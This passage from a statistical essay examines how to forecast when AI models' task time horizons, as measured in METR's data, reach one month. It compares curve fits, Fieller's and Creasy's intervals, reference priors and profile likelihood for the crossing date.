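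Older data might also help distinguish between the curves. METR's Thomas Kwa noted that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019 and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the full record best. Moss then refitted all four curves to the combined data. Their scores differed by at most about three points, and the older models introduced a kink that no single smooth curve fit well. Moss thinks it is probably better to leave the older models out.

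He also tried a curve with a singularity, a finite date at which the curve reaches infinity. The posterior for that date barely differed from the prior, so any crossing date from this curve would mostly reflect his assumptions. Comparing the posterior with the prior takes little work, and forecasters who fit curves with ceilings or singularities should publish the comparison.

### Why these intervals are too narrow

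Each interval in the table assumes that its curve is right. Moss adds that the intervals would be too narrow even if the curves were right, because he treats the human time for each task as known. Most of these times are averages of a few attempts, and Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% are experts' estimates. Moss did not have all the raw data needed to model the errors in these times.

He also assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, even for tasks that take a month or more. He saw little curvature in his diagnostic plot, but Nguyen and Fithian's spline has a clear bend.

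A forecaster can combine the curves by giving each one a probability. Suppose the four curves in Moss's analysis are equally likely and the saturating one never crosses the one-month threshold. The probability of never reaching the threshold is then 25%, and the combined 95% interval has no upper end. The same happens whenever the saturating curve has a probability above 2.5%, so the upper end depends almost entirely on how likely the forecaster thought that curve was beforehand. The median moves much less, from about March 2028 without the saturating curve to about June 2028 with it, by a rough calculation that treats each posterior as bell-shaped.

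At 80% success, the date also depends on how the horizon is defined. Moss distinguishes the typical horizon, for a task of average difficulty for its length, from the marginal horizon, for a task picked at random from all tasks of that length. The hardest tasks pull the marginal horizon down. His linear trend reaches one month in February 2029 by the typical definition and in October 2030 by the marginal one, which he considers the right one in practice. A statistician who works with METR suggested in reply that Moss's spread of difficulties includes errors in the estimated human times, which would make October 2030 too late. The two definitions agree at 50%, so this dispute does not affect the dates in the table.

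### How a posterior counts "never"

Some draws from a posterior have no future crossing, because the line slopes downwards or the curve levels off below the threshold. As with falling lines in a bootstrap, the forecaster should count these draws as "never" and place them after every calendar date. The forecaster can then read off the percentiles as usual, and the share of such draws is the probability of never crossing.

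The following hand calculation, again only an illustration, uses the four models from 2025 because their Fieller set has no upper end. It puts flat priors on the line's height and slope and on the logarithm of the scatter. The posterior for the line's height on any date is then a t-distribution centred on the fitted height, so the probability that the trend has crossed the threshold by that date follows directly from the test statistic T.

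| Date | Probability that the trend has reached 167 hours |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | 1.3% |
| 1 July 2026 | 10% |
| Early February 2027 | 50% |
| 1 January 2030 | 93% |
| 1 January 2100 | 96.6% |
| Ever | 96.7% |

The remaining 3.3% is the probability that the slope is zero or negative. A 95% equal-tailed interval starts in late February 2026, and its upper end is "never" because 3.3% is more than the 2.5% left at each end. The 90% interval runs from April 2026 to August 2033. These limits are the same as Fieller's once the impossible early dates are dropped. With the same priors, the probability of never crossing is 0.5% for the five models from 2025 and about 0.006% for the seven models from 2023 to 2025, so the intervals for both sets end on a date.

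A mean date would hide all this, and for the four models the mean does not exist. In 1,000 draws, the one with the slope closest to zero would typically put the crossing 200 to 300 years in the past or future, and would shift the average by two to four months by itself.

Using means for the linear curve causes Moss no problem in practice, because his 95% interval for the doubling time, 3.7 to 5.1 months, corresponds to slopes far from zero. For the four models, a better summary than a mean is a median of early February 2027, a middle 50% interval from early October 2026 to the end of July 2027, and a 3.3% probability of never crossing.

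### What requiring a positive slope settles

Nobody who follows AI believes the trend is falling, so it is reasonable to rule out negative slopes in advance. For the four models, this removes the 3.3% and leaves a 95% credible interval of late February 2026 to October 2031. The median moves only about eight days earlier.

But the new upper end depends on how much weight the prior gives to slopes just above zero, which are hard to distinguish from a flat line with only four models. With a prior that gives all positive slopes equal weight, the interval ends in October 2031. If the weight instead rises in proportion to the slope, making near-zero slopes unlikely, the same data give an interval that ends around the end of August 2028, about three years earlier.

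Another natural prior, which gives equal weight to every value of the logarithm of the doubling time, does not produce a valid posterior. It puts so much weight on very slow trends that the posterior's total probability is infinite and cannot be scaled to one. Software may still produce draws from such a model without any warning, but their percentiles would be meaningless.

If the prior requires a positive slope and gives all positive slopes equal weight, the mean crossing date goes from undefined to infinite. A forecaster can get a finite mean by choosing a prior that makes very slow trends unlikely enough, but that mean then depends heavily on a part of the prior that the forecaster cannot check against the data.

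### Creasy and Fieller in 1954

The argument over whether an interval for a ratio should always be bounded goes back to two consecutive papers in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* in 1954. In one, Fieller gave a fuller account of his method, and in the other, Monica Creasy derived different limits for the ratio of two normal means and compared them with his. Statisticians have since called it the Fieller–Creasy problem.

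Creasy's method resembles Ronald Fisher's fiducial argument, which turns the sampling error of an estimate into a probability distribution for the unknown quantity. Applying this argument to each of the two means gives a distribution for their ratio, and the percentiles of that distribution are the limits of the interval. With normal errors, the distribution equals the Bayesian posterior for the ratio under flat priors on both means. Its percentiles are finite, so the interval is always bounded.

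For the four models, this approach gives an interval from October 2023 to August 2031. The interval starts before any of the four models came out because it includes the falling lines at their calculated crossing dates, which are in the past. If those lines are counted as never reaching the threshold, the same distribution gives Fieller's limits. The two methods therefore differ here only in how they treat the 3.3% of lines that fall.

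Creasy's interval does not have guaranteed coverage. The table shows its coverage at a nominal 95%, from another hand calculation that assumes plenty of data and leaves out the error in the average score.

| True slope (standard errors above zero) | Coverage of Creasy's interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95% |
| 3 | 97.5% |
| 1 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 87% |
| 0.1 | 67% |
| 0.05 | 0% |

The coverage is good over nearly the whole range and then falls sharply. At 0.05 standard errors it is zero, because no sample gives an interval late enough to contain the true date. Fieller's set has 95% coverage in every row. Koschat (1987), in *A Characterization of the Fieller Solution*, proved an impossibility result like Gleser and Hwang's and showed that, within a large class of sensible procedures, only Fieller's has exact coverage.

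The argument continued after those proofs, because exact coverage does not answer the objection to confidence sets that exclude no values. Mendoza, in *Inferences on the ratio of normal means and other related problems*, points out that every data set produces such a set at some confidence level below 100%, and he calls this inadmissible. Ghosh (2011), in *Objective Priors*, says that frequentists have yet to agree on the best interval for the ratio. The University of Toronto lecture notes *Fieller's Problem* (2021) say the problem "to a certain extent is still unsolved".

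### Priors designed for a ratio

Bayesian statisticians have looked for a default prior that gives sensible intervals without any information from outside the data. Kim, Lee and Kang trace these attempts back to work by Kappenman and colleagues in 1970. José Bernardo proposed the best-known answer in 1977, a reference prior. It maximises the expected distance between the prior and the posterior, so that the data have as much influence as possible on the quantity of interest. For a ratio φ of two means with equal and known variances, the reference prior is flat in the second mean and has a density in φ proportional to

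1 / √(1 + φ²)

Mendoza explains that averaging the likelihood over the second mean with equal weights leaves a function of φ whose tails shrink like 1/φ, too slowly for a probability distribution. The extra factor makes the tails shrink like 1/φ², which is just fast enough. The posterior then has percentiles but no mean, even in the standard default analysis of a ratio.

*Bayes factors for Fieller's problem* (Barbieri, Liseo and Petrella, 2000) studied tests of whether the ratio equals a given value. It found that Jeffreys' priors, an older type of default, led to milder versions of the classical difficulties, while reference priors seemed to correct them. *Bayesian and conditional frequentist analyses of the Fieller's problem. A critical review* (Liseo, 2003) compares the Bayesian methods with frequentist ones that take into account the kind of sample observed.

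The reference prior has good frequentist coverage in the cases people have checked. Ghosh says an objective prior can give credible intervals with the target coverage even in small or moderate samples. Ghosh, Datta and colleagues (*Likelihood-based inference for the ratios of regression coefficients in linear models*, 2006) simulated 1,000 experiments of 36 observations each, with a poorly determined denominator. They built nominal 95% sets from likelihoods averaged under three reference priors, and these sets contained the true ratio in 96% to 97% of the experiments. Their average length was about 19.5 under two of the priors and 7.3 under the third, which the researchers recommend.

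Ghosh and colleagues also warn that coverage is not guaranteed when the denominator is close to zero. They suggest requiring only that coverage be right on average over some proper prior for the parameters. This seems reasonable for a forecaster who considers a nearly flat trend very unlikely, but the interval may still fail if the trend is nearly flat.

Reference priors are also meant for people with no outside information. A forecaster usually has some, such as METR's data on older models, and would do better to include it explicitly in the prior than to use a default that gives falling trends the same weight as rising ones.

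### Profile likelihood for curved trends

A forecaster who wants to avoid priors but needs a curved trend can use the profile likelihood, which also underlies the likelihood-ratio intervals for the median effective dose. The likelihood measures how probable the observed data are under given parameter values. For each candidate date, the forecaster refits the curve so that it equals the threshold on that date, then compares the likelihood of this fit with that of the unconstrained fit.

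The usual 95% interval includes a date if twice the drop in log-likelihood is at most 3.84. With a quadratic trend, for example, fixing the crossing date determines the intercept, so the refit estimates only the slope and curvature.

For a straight line with normal errors, this is Fieller's method in another form. Ghosh and colleagues show that twice the drop is

n · ln( 1 + T² / (n − 2) )

for a line fitted to n points, where T is the statistic from Fieller's test. It rises and falls with T², so the two methods rank the dates identically. The profile likelihood also levels off above zero for very distant dates instead of vanishing, which is why it can give an unbounded set.

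However, the cutoff of 3.84 is a large-sample approximation. For the seven models it gives early May 2027 to late June 2028, with actual coverage of about 89%, while Fieller's method gives late March 2027 to early October 2028. For the four models the cutoff gives July 2026 to September 2028, with coverage of about 79%. That interval looks precise only because the cutoff does not account for how poorly four points determine the scatter. With a straight line, replacing the cutoff with the value that corresponds to the critical t gives Fieller's limits exactly. With a curved trend, the forecaster can choose a cutoff by simulating data from the fitted curve and seeing how large the drop usually is at the true date.

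A Bayesian analysis differs from profile likelihood mainly in averaging over the other parameters instead of setting them to their best values for each date. Berger, Liseo and Wolpert (1999), in *Integrated likelihood methods for eliminating nuisance parameters*, review this averaging as a method in its own right. The result depends on the weights used. Ghosh and colleagues found that averaging a ratio's likelihood with Jeffreys' prior gives back the profile likelihood, including its unbounded sets.

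A forecaster can test "never" in the same way as a date. With a saturating curve, the forecaster refits the trend with its ceiling held below the threshold, and keeps "never" in the confidence set if that curve fits almost as well as the best one. "Never" would probably stay in the set on METR's data, because Moss's saturating curve almost never reaches a one-month time horizon and predicts the existing results about as well as the curves that do.
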